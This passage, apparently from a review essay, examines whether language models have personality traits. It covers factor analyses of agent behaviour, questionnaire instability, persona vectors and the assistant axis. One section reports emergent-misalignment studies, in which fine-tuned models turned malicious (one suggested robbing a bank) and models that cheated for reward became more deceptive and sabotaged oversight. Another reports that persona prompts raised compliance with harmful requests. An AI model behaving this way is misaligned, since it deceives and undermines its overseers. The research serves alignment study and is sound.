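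Subtracting the average effect of the harness may not solve this problem. A form that requires a plan will have a larger effect on a model that rarely plans than on one that always does, so subtracting the same amount from both leaves part of the harness's effect in their scores. Leaving out one kind of task at a time never removes all the Terminal-Bench runs, because they fall under six of the 12 kinds. Repeating the analysis without the Terminus-2 runs would be a better check. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many such runs there were.

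The method also misses any planning that does not appear in the record. If a developer withholds part of a model's reasoning text, the model will seem to plan less than it does. This might contribute to the low planful scores of most OpenAI models, but it is unlikely to explain them fully. GPT-OSS-20B scored -1.71 even though its weights are public and anyone who runs it can record everything it writes.

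### Actions without the wording

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring what happens to the files an agent edits. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues analysed about 154,000 runs by 38 models in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), using one harness with small adjustments for different model families. At each point in a run, they calculated what share of a known correct repair was still missing from the code. This share starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the repair is complete.

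Backtracking is the current distance minus the lowest distance reached so far. If a model reduces the distance from 1.0 to 0.5 and then undoes an edit, raising it to 0.7, its backtracking is 0.2. The calculation does not depend on how the model describes its work.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same share of problems on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software repairs, but average backtracking peaked at 0.047 for Gemini and 0.014 for Claude. Gemini also wrote and ran its own small tests throughout, while Claude increasingly used the project's existing tests towards the end.

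Zhao and colleagues gave these two models nearly equal planful scores, -0.49 and -0.34. Someone who used that factor to choose between them would miss a threefold difference in peak backtracking. Gupta and colleagues did not run a factor analysis, so it is unclear whether backtracking belongs to a broader dimension. Their measure also needs a known correct answer, which is rarely available outside tests.

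### Names and what they imply

A factor's name can suggest more than its features support. The feature with the highest loading on the responsible factor is "clout", a LIWC score for language that suggests status and confidence, followed by words that refer to other people. A responsible person keeps commitments and takes care over work, but none of the factor's main features concerns either. A model that abandoned half its tasks could still score high if it wrote "we" and "please" often enough.

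The choice of Big Five counterparts has the same problem. Zhao and colleagues matched the "responsible" factor to agreeableness because of its cooperative language, but in humans, responsibility is mainly part of conscientiousness. A manager who picked a "responsible" model for accounting work would probably expect it to be conscientious.

"Absolutist" is also misleading. A model that says all tests passed and no errors remain uses two of the factor's typical words, but its report may be accurate. "Talkative" suggests length, which that factor does not measure. Plain descriptions such as "cooperative wording" and "full sentences" would be less memorable but would describe only what the features contain.

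Weiss treats the names of ape factors as hypotheses, and researchers could do the same here. If the responsible factor measures responsibility, models that score high on it should leave fewer tasks unfinished and report more of their own errors. The only related evidence so far is that these models succeed at fewer tasks (-0.31). That may have little to do with responsibility, because newer models also score lower on the factor (its correlation with release date is -0.68). Newer models are also more planful (0.42), so some of the six dimensions partly reflect changes in developers' training methods.

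Planfulness correlates with success at 0.38, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that it directly helps models succeed. The correlation alone cannot establish this, particularly since newer models may be both more planful and more capable for separate reasons. Researchers could test the claim by instructing the same model to plan more or less and comparing the results.

### Comparison with self-reported traits

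The factors correlated only weakly with the models' self-reported Big Five scores. The average absolute correlation was 0.11, and none of the correlations was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The energetic factor had a correlation of 0.07 with extraversion, and the planful factor had a correlation of 0.12 with conscientiousness. The responsible factor had a correlation of -0.20 with agreeableness, although Zhao and colleagues expected a positive one.

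They compare these figures with a correlation of about 0.30 between people's self-reported traits and matching behaviour, but their data do not clearly rule out a correlation of that size in models. The reported significance levels imply a sample of about 65 models, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly -0.18 to 0.31 for the correlation between extraversion and the energetic factor.

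The factors and the traits they are paired with are also only loosely matched. Extraversion in people covers much more than narrating one's own checks, so a low correlation may mean that the factor is a poor measure of extraversion. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) provides a closer comparison because its 20 behavioural patterns and its questionnaires have the same psychological basis, but the two still differed substantially.

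The same work found that a model's behavioural profile was reproducible within one kind of prompt but changed when the model went from making its own decisions to giving advice or carrying out tasks. The six factors come almost entirely from prompts where models carry out tasks, so they may not describe how the same models advise a user.

### A human word study repeated with personas

Researchers can also look for dimensions by repeating the research that produced a human taxonomy. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (Mercer, Martin and Swatton, 2025) did this for HEXACO, which adds a sixth dimension, honesty-humility, to five that broadly resemble the Big Five. In the original 2004 study, 310 people rated themselves on 1,710 adjectives. Mercer and colleagues had GPT-4 write 310 biographies, with occupations chosen to match the census of England and Wales,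 and then answer as each character.

A ten-factor solution had the highest average alpha, at 0.73, though the alphas of individual factors ranged from 0.33 to 0.96. Several factors resembled human dimensions in reverse, including dishonesty, disagreeableness and introversion. Human emotionality split into three factors, one of which was mainly about gender, with "womanly" and "gentlemanlike" at opposite ends. Two factors had no clear human counterpart. One separated heroic characters from sedate ones, and the other concerned elegance and artistic taste.

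The dishonesty factor then disappeared in a second set of characters, most of whom had professional jobs. Mercer and colleagues attributed this mainly to the biographies, in which GPT-4 had given these characters mild faults such as bad time management, while the first set had a wider range of faults. All the characters in the second set gave themselves the same rating on each of 44 adjectives, including "deceitful" and "untrustworthy", so those words could not contribute to any factor.

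These factors therefore describe how GPT-4 varies its characters, whose dispositions depend on their biographies. They are not evidence that GPT-4 itself is more or less honest than another model. The study also used self-ratings, which are narrower evidence about personality than the title of the human taxonomy might suggest.

### Four axes chosen in advance

Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, measured the behaviour of ten small models (1.7 to 9 billion parameters) on four dimensions chosen in advance. These were reactivity (how much answers change with context), compliance, sociality (attention to relationships without being asked for it) and resilience (performance under stress).

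The compliance results show why such axes need checking. Jeong measured whether a model followed formatting instructions and whether it abandoned an opinion during five rounds of pressure from a user. Two models did well on formatting but behaved in opposite ways under pressure:

| Model | Formatting score | Opinions abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.95 | 0% |
| Gemma 2 | 0.90 | 100% |

Across the nine instruction-tuned models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.002. Jeong concludes that the measures are fully independent, but with only nine models the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about -0.66 to 0.67. His claim that the four axes are largely independent has the same limitation, because a correlation would have to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant. The contrast between Qwen3 and Gemma 2 still shows that one compliance score can hide a difference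 that matters to users.

Because Jeong fixed the axes in advance, he could design situations that bring out yielding to pressure, which an ordinary software task may never do. But he cannot tell whether the behaviours within an axis vary together unless his data include enough models.

### Values from real conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) starts from conversations rather than agent tasks. It draws its list of values from real interactions with language models and arranges them in a hierarchy.

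However, a hierarchy of values differs from a set of factors because it can group two values by meaning, even if models that express one are no more likely to express the other. To turn the hierarchy into trait dimensions, researchers would have to count how often many different models express each value in comparable conversations, then find which values vary together.

### Do the dimensions agree?

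The sets of dimensions have few obvious matches, even with the self-reported factors from Contreras's questionnaire included:

| Source | What differed | Evidence | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Models | Agent runs | Planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic, absolutist |
| Contreras | Models | Self-reports | Responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness, verbosity |
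| Jeong | Small models | Test situations | Reactivity, compliance, sociality, resilience |
| Mercer and colleagues | GPT-4 characters | Self-ratings | Ten, including dishonesty, introversion and unconscientiousness |

Some similar-sounding dimensions cover different things. Talkative models write full sentences, while Contreras's verbosity covers disclaimers and offers of help. The factor for planful models comes from written plans, and the one for conscientious characters comes from adjectives such as "messy".

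Yielding to the user is the most plausible shared topic. It appears in Jeong's compliance axis and, less directly, in Contreras's deference factor, which combines keeping to a request with withholding judgement. Jeong's results suggest that the two may need separate scores. Zhao and colleagues had no category for yielding, so their six factors are not evidence for or against it. Averages over ordinary runs would also hide rare harmful behaviour.

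Researchers studying animals could use target rotation to compare factors across studies because the raters used the same words, but these studies of models have no common set of items. Researchers could instead score the same models with several methods and check whether, for example, models that describe themselves as deferential also give up their opinions under pressure. No one has done this yet, so no broad dimension has support from more than one of these methods.

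## What counts as one individual when the subject is a language model?

A trait factor found in chimpanzees describes how members of one species differ. The studies of questionnaires and agent runs counted each named model as one individual, so GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 each contributed one row to the same table. That table mixes different sizes of one model, successive versions from one company and the products of rival companies. It may be less like a group of chimpanzees than like several generations of a few families, or a set of species with one animal from each.

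This affects what a factor means, because two dispositions can go together between groups and pull apart within them. In this invented example, two companies have three models each, and each cell gives a model's scores for caution and answer length:

| | Oldest model | Middle model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Company B | 5, 7 | 6, 6 | 7, 5 |

Within each company, the correlation between caution and answer length is -1, so the more cautious models write shorter answers. Across all six models it is 0.71, because company B's models are more cautious and write longer answers than company A's. A factor that combined caution with length would help a customer choose between the companies, but it would mislead an engineer at company A into expecting a more cautious version to write longer answers.

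### Weights, systems, characters and conversations

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which entity would be the subject if language models had minds. A trait study doesn't need a mind, but it does need something with fairly stable dispositions, and the candidates are similar:

| Candidate | What stays the same | What still varies |
|---|---|---|
| A set of weights (the numbers that training fixes) | The weights | Instructions, character, conversation, settings |
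| A deployed system | Weights, standing instructions and tools | Users, tasks and conversations |
| A persona | A recognisable character | Tasks, conversations and sometimes the weights |
| A single conversation | The shared text and usually the weights | The character, which can change partway |

Most studies treat the weights as the individual, which are the easiest candidate to identify. Beckmann and Butlin report an objection from the philosopher David Chalmers, who argues that a model's behavior varies too much across contexts for any coherent description to fit. A trait study can measure how much the behavior varies.

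Users interact with a deployed system, which can change while its name stays the same. A company can rewrite the system's instructions without changing the model's weights, and some services pass a conversation from one model to another.

Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models adopt 275 personas, such as "analyst" and "ghost", and recorded the models' internal activity. Between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, explained 70 per cent of the variation among the personas. The largest dimension separated personas close to the usual helpful assistant from fantastical ones, and it was similar in all three models. These dimensions describe differences between personas within a model, so they need not match factors found by comparing models.

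A single conversation has some continuity because the model stores intermediate results for each piece of text and uses them later. But the model's character can change during the conversation. In one case, a user's questions about inner experience gradually led Qwen 3 32B to claim that it was conscious. Beckmann and Butlin shifted the results stored from the model's own turns towards the usual assistant and left the text unchanged. When they then asked ten times who the model was, the unaltered version always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the altered version always called itself a "language model". This is a small test of one model, but it suggests that a conversation's history can change dispositions while the weights stay fixed.

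### One model in four kinds of request

In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Haoze Liu and colleagues measured how much a model's behaviour changes with its role. They took 20 behavioural patterns from human questionnaires on conscientiousness, risk-taking, giving way to others, honesty and humility, and impulsiveness. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 3,200 scenarios, which gave 40 for each pattern in each of four kinds of request:

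- **First-person choice:** the model decides what it would do.
- **Everyday advice:** it advises a user on an ordinary situation.
- **Task advice:** it recommends a strategy for a piece of work.
- **Task execution:** it does the work.

Each scenario offered a choice between two reasonable courses of action. In one about organisation, six bags of groceries were mixed up in a kitchen, and the model could either sort them or leave them and find things when needed. For each pattern, Liu and colleagues counted how often a model chose the option that indicated more of that pattern. The resulting 20 percentages formed the model's profile.

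| Profiles compared within a model | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the scenarios for one kind of request | 0.93 |
| Everyday advice and task advice | 0.89 |
| All pairs of different requests | 0.76 (range 0.37 to 0.97) |
| First-person choice and task execution | 0.63 |

Measurement error explains little of the drop, since correcting for it raises the 0.63 only to about 0.65. For a single pattern, a model's highest and lowest percentages across the four kinds of request differed by 23 points on average. A developer who asked a model what it would do could therefore get a repeatable answer that poorly predicted how it carries out tasks.

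The high correlations are weaker evidence for traits than they seem, because they compare the 20 patterns within one model. Suppose model A chooses the fair option in 90 per cent of first-person scenarios, the organised one in 80 per cent and the thrilling one in 10 per cent. In tasks, its figures are 85, 80 and 15. Model B's figures are 85, 80 and 15 in the scenarios and 90, 80 and 10 in the tasks. Each model's two profiles correlate at more than 0.99, yet the models' order on fairness and thrill-seeking reverses between the scenarios and the tasks. A trait also requires models to keep roughly the same order, as Uher's apes did when she and her colleagues retested them.

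Liu and colleagues compared the profiles of nine open models, all from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Two were versions of Llama 3.1 8B with small add-ons trained on good and bad medical data. The nine models are therefore not all unrelated cases, and the results provide little evidence about the leading models of 2026.

Models' self-reports on the original questionnaires differed from their behaviour by 23 percentage points on average. The largest gap, 48 points, was for acting rashly when upset, and there models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were in the scenarios. Liu and colleagues used the human questionnaires only to decide which situations to cover, and they reported the 20 patterns separately. Reporting them separately avoids assuming the patterns group as they do in people, but the list still leaves out dispositions that human questionnaires don't cover,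 such as adding unrequested detail.

### Reordered questions and changed personas

Changes much smaller than a new role, such as reordering the questions, can also alter a questionnaire score. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, each in 250 different orders. Random word choice was turned off and each model could see its earlier answers, so only the order changed. Larger models were more consistent, but even in those with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

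The 0.3 figure applies to single questions. The Big Five Inventory has about nine questions per trait, and if their shifts were independent, the trait score would vary by only about 0.3 / √9 = 0.1. If a new order pushed all nine answers in the same direction, the score would move by the full 0.3. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour, but their questionnaire data can't establish that.

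Letting models see their earlier answers made the larger ones more consistent and the smaller ones less consistent. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues also found in *CAPE* that conversation history made the answers of seven models more consistent. A model that can see its previous answers can match them, so this consistency may not carry over to a new conversation.

A model's trait scores can also vary with its settings. *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) tested six models at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Across the six models, higher temperatures went with lower neuroticism scores (-0.59) and higher extraversion scores (0.50). The paper also groups the models by their scores and links the groups to design features, but it cannot separate the influence of design from that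 of training data because the models differ in both.

Assigning a model a character can make its scores more or less steady, depending on the character. In the study by Tosato and colleagues, scores varied less when models played a Buddhist monk than when they answered as the default assistant, and varied more when they played a person with schizophrenia. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), which tested 41 personas on multiple-choice questions, found less instability in larger models.

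A persona can also stay stable across separate conversations but change during a single one. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models answered a symptom questionnaire as the same patient in 50 separate conversations, and in five of six models, scores typically varied by only 2 to 4 per cent. During a longer conversation on neutral subjects, however, symptom scores rose in four of five models. In *Stable Personas* (2026), observers' ratings of the most strongly drawn characters fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points between the 6th and 18th turns, a change that self-reports alone would not have revealed because they hardly moved.

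### Six features of personality

In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn and colleagues list six features that define personality traits in people and argue that language models fully meet none of them when they answer Big Five tests. The animal studies described earlier can serve as a comparison:

| Feature | Language models, mostly on questionnaires | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Internal basis | Mixed evidence | Plausible, but ratings alone cannot show it |
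| Stability over time | Few retests, with mixed results | Good for some traits, such as chimpanzee dominance |
| Consistency across situations | Scores change with wording and persona | Weak in the zoo apes |
| Differences between individuals | Mostly the same socially desirable profile | Clear |
| Influence on behaviour | Mixed evidence | Ratings predict behaviour for some traits |
| Useful summary of behaviour | Many human items make no sense | Partial, since human trait words group differently |

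Of the six requirements, animals clearly meet only the one that individuals differ. They meet the stability and behaviour requirements on some traits, and largely fail the consistency requirement. Uher and colleagues noted that people's behaviour is similarly inconsistent. If a trait had to meet all six requirements fully, researchers would have to stop speaking of personality in apes, and perhaps in people. It is more useful to ask how far a particular disposition meets each requirement.

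The argument is stronger as a criticism of Big Five tests. Zierahn and colleagues accept that models may have other stable characteristics that meet all six requirements, and they suggest that one candidate is how strictly a model follows instructions. Their later study of 244 models also found that models respond to questionnaires in similar ways, but this does not rule out such characteristics, because models differ more in agent runs.

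Two of the verdicts depend on what counts as the individual. Zierahn and colleagues treat a model's readiness to adopt an assigned personality as evidence of inconsistency. But playing a villain on request doesn't make an actor an inconsistent person, and if each persona is a separate individual, two personas should differ. Changes in a model's answers when the questions are reordered are better evidence of inconsistency, because nobody has asked the model to behave differently.

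Stability over time also means something different for a set of weights, which does not age. *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (2023) found limited agreement between two test occasions. With fixed weights, disagreement between occasions must come from randomness or from how the researchers ran the test. If the model is a commercial service, the company may also have changed the model or its instructions.

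Evidence that traits have an internal basis in language models has grown. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) searched one 8-billion-parameter model for activity patterns that distinguished high-trait from low-trait reactions to the same situation. The pattern they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of 500 careless ones. After they reworded the reactions, the counts were 349 and 20, so the pattern did not depend on particular words. Strengthening or weakening the chosen patterns changed the model's choices in new situations. Liu and colleagues did something similar in seven models. On average, they could raise the share of scenarios in which a model took a given option from 21 per cent to 83 per cent, or lower it to 10 per cent.

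These interventions show that internal activity can cause a disposition, but not that it explains the ordinary differences between models. Zhang and colleagues could not have discovered a different set of dimensions, because they searched for the Big Five. The interventions can also produce the right choice for the wrong reason. In the grocery scenario, one internal adjustment made a model leave the bags packed and give a preference for flexibility as its reason. Another, which Liu and colleagues derived from final answers instead of reasons, made it leave them packed and say it was "not really in the mood". Both versions would get the same score for organisation if only their choices were counted.

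### Models are related to one another

Even if researchers agree to treat each set of weights as an individual, those individuals are not independent. Developers often build a new model by training an older one further, and *PhyloLM* (2024) shows that related models resemble each other enough to reveal which descend from which. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) explains that the method treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's reply as a variant of that gene. The method exactly recovered the known relationships among five Mistral models. An ancestral model such as Mistral 7B, unlike the common ancestor of chimpanzees and bonobos, may still be in use and appear in the same sample as its descendants.

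Models can also inherit from outside their own family. The model that Zhang and colleagues studied began as Meta's Llama, which DeepSeek then trained on the outputs of its own model, R1. A simple tree gives each model only one parent, so it cannot show that this model descends from both Llama and R1.

Shared data and methods may make even unrelated models alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time in one collection of 349 models and 60 per cent in another of 71. These rates were at least about double what chance would produce. Agreement was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

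Related models therefore provide less information than the same number of independent models. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. For *k* cases with an average correlation of *r* between them, it is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine judge models from seven families. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the effective sample size was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2.

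When models fall into families, *k* − 1 becomes the average number of relatives each model has in the sample. Zhao and colleagues analysed 80 models and published 78 sets of scores from 11 developers, including 18 from OpenAI and 14 from Anthropic. On average, each set shares its developer with 9.5 others. On the planful factor, 15 of OpenAI's 18 scores are below average, while all 20 from Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu are above it. The published scores give a correlation of about 0.48 between models from the same developer, so the effective sample size is

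78 / (1 + 9.5 × 0.48) ≈ 14.

For the other five factors, the within-developer correlation ranges from 0.05 to 0.37, which gives between 53 and 17 effective cases.

These figures apply to averages. For a correlation between two measures, the effective number of models depends on the product of the measures' within-developer correlations. If both are 0.48, the effective number is 78 / (1 + 9.5 × 0.48²), or about 24. A correlation must then reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, compared with 0.22 for 78 independent models. If task success depends on the developer as strongly as planfulness does, the correlation of 0.38 between them would fall just short of significance.

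The calculation also assumes that models from different developers are unrelated, so the true numbers may be lower. Contreras checked whether his factors depended on any one developer, but Zhao and colleagues did not.

Researchers could also subtract each developer's average from its models' scores before the factor analysis. Any factors that remained would describe differences among related models, as the chimpanzee factors describe differences within a species. To find out how developers differ, researchers would have to analyse the averages, but 11 developers are too few for a factor analysis, and testing more versions of GPT would not increase the number of developers.

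## When do human trait words describe models well?

Language models learned how to behave from human writing, which no animal did, so human trait words have a better chance of fitting models than they had of fitting apes. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make the fullest case for this in *The Persona Selection Model*, written for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.

Marks and colleagues argue that a model learns many characters by predicting text. To continue a novel or a forum thread, it has to represent what the people in the text want and how they tend to behave. Developers then train the model on conversations between a user and an "Assistant". Marks and colleagues think this refines one of the existing characters instead of creating something new. If so, the Assistant's traits largely determine what users see, and people can reason about those traits as they would about the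 traits of a character in a story.

Some of the evidence comes from what models write. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Other evidence comes from models' internal features. Features that respond to sarcasm or sycophancy in human writing also make the Assistant sarcastic or sycophantic when researchers strengthen them.

Marks and colleagues compare this reuse of characters to the reuse of forelimb bones in evolution, the same comparison Weiss made for ape personality. It fits better here in one respect, because the Assistant develops from characters that the same network learned earlier. But those characters come from writing about people, which includes villains, saints and stereotypes, so their traits may not go together in the way they do in real people.

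The theory is also hard to test. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said the equation was incorrect, then said on the next line that it was true. Marks and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a model's limited ability to play its character. They may be right, but if human-like behaviour supports the theory and strange behaviour is explained as a failure to play the character, little could count against it. Experiments that change a model's character and measure the consequences are better evidence.

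### From a trait word to a direction

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that corresponds to a trait. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, later applied it to 53 traits. It has five steps:

1. Write pairs of opposite instructions. For impoliteness, one tells the model to be harsh and the other tells it to stay polite.
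2. Have the model answer the same questions under both instructions, and use a judge model to check which answers show the trait.
3. At one layer of the network, average the activations for the answers that show the trait, and do the same for those that don't.
4. Subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the persona vector, *v*.
5. To monitor the model, measure how far a new answer's activations lie along *v*. To steer it, add *αv* to the activations as it writes, where *α* sets the strength.

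This invented example uses two numbers per activation, though real activations contain thousands. If harsh answers average (0.9, 0.4) and polite ones average (0.3, 0.4), then *v*, the harsh average minus the polite one, is (0.6, 0). Only the first number affects an answer's position along *v*, so a new answer at (0.8, 0.1) lies near the harsh end. Adding 0.5*v* to the polite average moves it to (0.6, 0.4), halfway to the harsh average.

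Chen and colleagues built vectors for evil, sycophancy and the tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, adding a vector produced the corresponding behaviour, and both prompts and training data could move a model along it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) add in *The Assistant Axis* that the vectors could detect changes in behaviour caused by further training. A developer could notice that a new version had become more sycophantic without waiting for users to complain. But the method starts with a trait word, so, like a questionnaire, it finds only traits that somebody has thought of.

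### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this did not happen after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The effect apparently depended on what the code implied about its writer, not on the flaws alone.

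Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then trained GPT-4o on one set at a time and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

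Wrong answers in every field caused broad misalignment, and correct ones did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Wang and colleagues also varied the kind of training:

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice, in a model without safety training | Broad misalignment, from a starting rate of 7 per cent on a few topics |
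| Rewards for wrong advice | Broad misalignment |
| Real programming tasks on which the model cheated for reward | No broad misalignment, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
| Insecure code, then 200 harmless examples | Misalignment disappeared |

The result with rewards is informative because a reward score contains far less information than 6,000 written answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on something already present in the model. They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features. Of the 2.1 million features, the one they called the "toxic persona" controlled the misalignment most strongly. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. It also sometimes signaled misalignment before the test answers showed any.

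Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, but this rate comes from steering, not from training on bad data. They also searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

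These experiments are the best evidence for human vocabulary. "Malicious character" predicts what the retrained models do far better than "writer of insecure code". But the character seems to come from fiction more than from any pattern in how real people differ. A real programmer who leaves security holes in code is probably just careless. The character also doesn't match any one of the Big Five traits, though low agreeableness comes closest. The experiments therefore support using human characters to describe models much more than they support using the human taxonomy.

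Even describing a model as a villain can mislead. Models that had cheated on programming tasks became more deceptive without becoming generally malicious. A researcher could have missed the deception by testing only for villainy, or wrongly predicted general malice after seeing the deception.

The "Dark Triad", a taxonomy of harmful human traits, may fit more closely. It consists of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency towards strategic manipulation). Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, first measured how these traits relate to empathy, moral choices and deception in 318 people. They then trained language models on questionnaire items, in some cases as few as 36, and report that the models' behaviour shifted in ways that closely resembled the human profiles, so the models had evidently learned more than the answers to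 those items. But the researchers trained these traits into the models, so the result does not show that ordinary models differ from one another in narcissism.

### The assistant axis

If the Assistant is one character among many, we should be able to measure where it sits among them. Lu and colleagues did this by having Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play the 275 personas mentioned earlier. They subtracted the average activations for these roles from the average activations when the model answered as itself. The resulting direction is the assistant axis, and the default Assistant lies near one end of it.

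The axis resembled the first principal component of the roles, so it was not simply a product of the subtraction. The roles' positions along that component correlated at more than 0.92 between every pair of models.

Lu and colleagues then tested whether the axis predicts behaviour. They gave Qwen a role in one turn and a harmful request in the next. The further its first answer lay from the Assistant, the more often it complied. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in compliance. The role also mattered, since "demon" gave more harmful answers than "angel" even though the two lay about equally far from the Assistant.

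They also intervened by setting a minimum position on the axis and correcting any activation that fell below it. If the minimum is 3, the method moves an activation at 2 up to 3, towards the Assistant, and leaves an activation at 4 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to prompts that assign a dangerous persona by nearly 60 per cent without reducing performance on four tests of ability.

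A model's position on the axis is less stable than a trait should be. It stayed near the Assistant in conversations about programming and writing, but drifted away when users described emotional distress or pressed the model about its own nature. The latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position. In Allport and Odbert's terms, this looks more like a passing state. Two models also cannot be ranked by position, because each has its own axis and scale.

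### Familiar words in unfamiliar groups

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 trait words in place of roles. In Gemma and Qwen, the largest component ran from "calm", "methodical" and "conscientious" to "edgy" and "mercurial". In Llama it ran from "diplomatic", "supportive" and "conscientious" to "flippant", "petty" and "bitter". In the Big Five, "calm" would fall under neuroticism, "methodical" under conscientiousness and "supportive" under agreeableness, but here they are at the same end of one dimension.

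This resembles Zierahn and colleagues' finding that four of five questionnaire dimensions merged, although Lu and colleagues compared characters within a model and Zierahn and colleagues compared different models. Both results might reflect the distinction between what developers encourage and what they discourage. Lu and colleagues' components also depend on their list of 240 words, which they drew up with help from Claude Sonnet 4.

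As with apes, individual human trait words are useful for describing models, but it is doubtful that the human grouping of traits applies. *A Case for Model Persona Research* defines personas loosely as collections of correlated tendencies and says that some of the important personas may be specific to AI.

### Representing a trait and differing in it

A direction for a concept in a language model shows that the model represents that concept, and models represent most concepts that people write about. Lu and colleagues could find a direction for "pirate," but that doesn't mean commercial models differ in how much they behave like pirates.

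The same caution applies to the Big Five. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explain its answers. They gave the explanations back to the model as character descriptions and asked it ten general questions. They then used regression to find the direction in the model's activations that best predicted each trait score. The five directions were largely separate. They also distinguished adjectives for the high end of each trait from adjectives for the low end, although the regression had not used those adjectives.

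The model represents the Big Five as fairly distinct traits, but the directions in which its activations varied most were almost at right angles to the trait directions. This is weaker evidence against the Big Five than it seems, because activations also encode an answer's subject and grammar. In Lu and colleagues' data, the components that separate personas accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, so most of the variation inside a model may have nothing to do with its dispositions.

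Steering with the Big Five directions gave mixed results. When the model had to choose five statements about itself from a list of ten, adding the extraversion direction reliably changed its choices. In open-ended writing, the effect was limited, and other information in the prompt could override it. Testing with only the list would have made the method look much more powerful than it is.

### An audit of 53 traits

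Zeng and colleagues tested which traits two open models show by default and which they show only with steering. The traits included the Big Five and others relevant to therapy, teaching and work as an agent. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100. A trait counted as a default if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering raised its score by no more than 10 points. It counted as steerable if it scored below 70 without steering and steering raised its score by at least 10 points. The remaining traits counted as resistant to steering.

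| Kind of trait | Number | Qwen3-8B: default, steerable, resistant | gpt-oss-20b: default, steerable, resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 17 | 6, 10, 1 | 6, 10, 1 |
| General, including the Big Five | 19 | 3, 16, 0 | 7, 7, 4 |
| Primary teaching | 8 | 6, 2, 0 | 7, 1, 0 |
| Work as an agent | 9 | 9, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 0 |

The general traits for gpt-oss-20b total 18 because the model refused to produce examples of "evil", so Zeng and colleagues could not extract a vector for that trait directly. They instead extracted one from a version of the model retrained to be less scrupulous and added it to the original. The average score for evil then reached 62, though answers varied widely. A trait can therefore be missing because of the method, as neuroticism apparently was in some of the chimpanzee studies.

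All nine agent traits, among them "goal-oriented", "collaborative" and "ethical", were defaults in both models. These words may describe the models correctly, but they cannot help anyone choose between them. All nine may also reflect a general impression of competence. The judge was gpt-oss-20b itself, and it gave high scores for both "ethical" and "opportunistic", even though the researchers' definition of "opportunistic" links it to a risk of cutting corners.

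The therapy traits better separated good conduct from bad. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the 17 as desirable. Six of those were defaults in both models, and no undesirable trait was. This evidence comes from one expert's judgement and two fairly small models. The therapy traits had an advantage over the Big Five because they named specific conduct, such as reassuring a patient too early, whereas "agreeable" could cover both that and genuine empathy.

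### Instructing, describing and predicting

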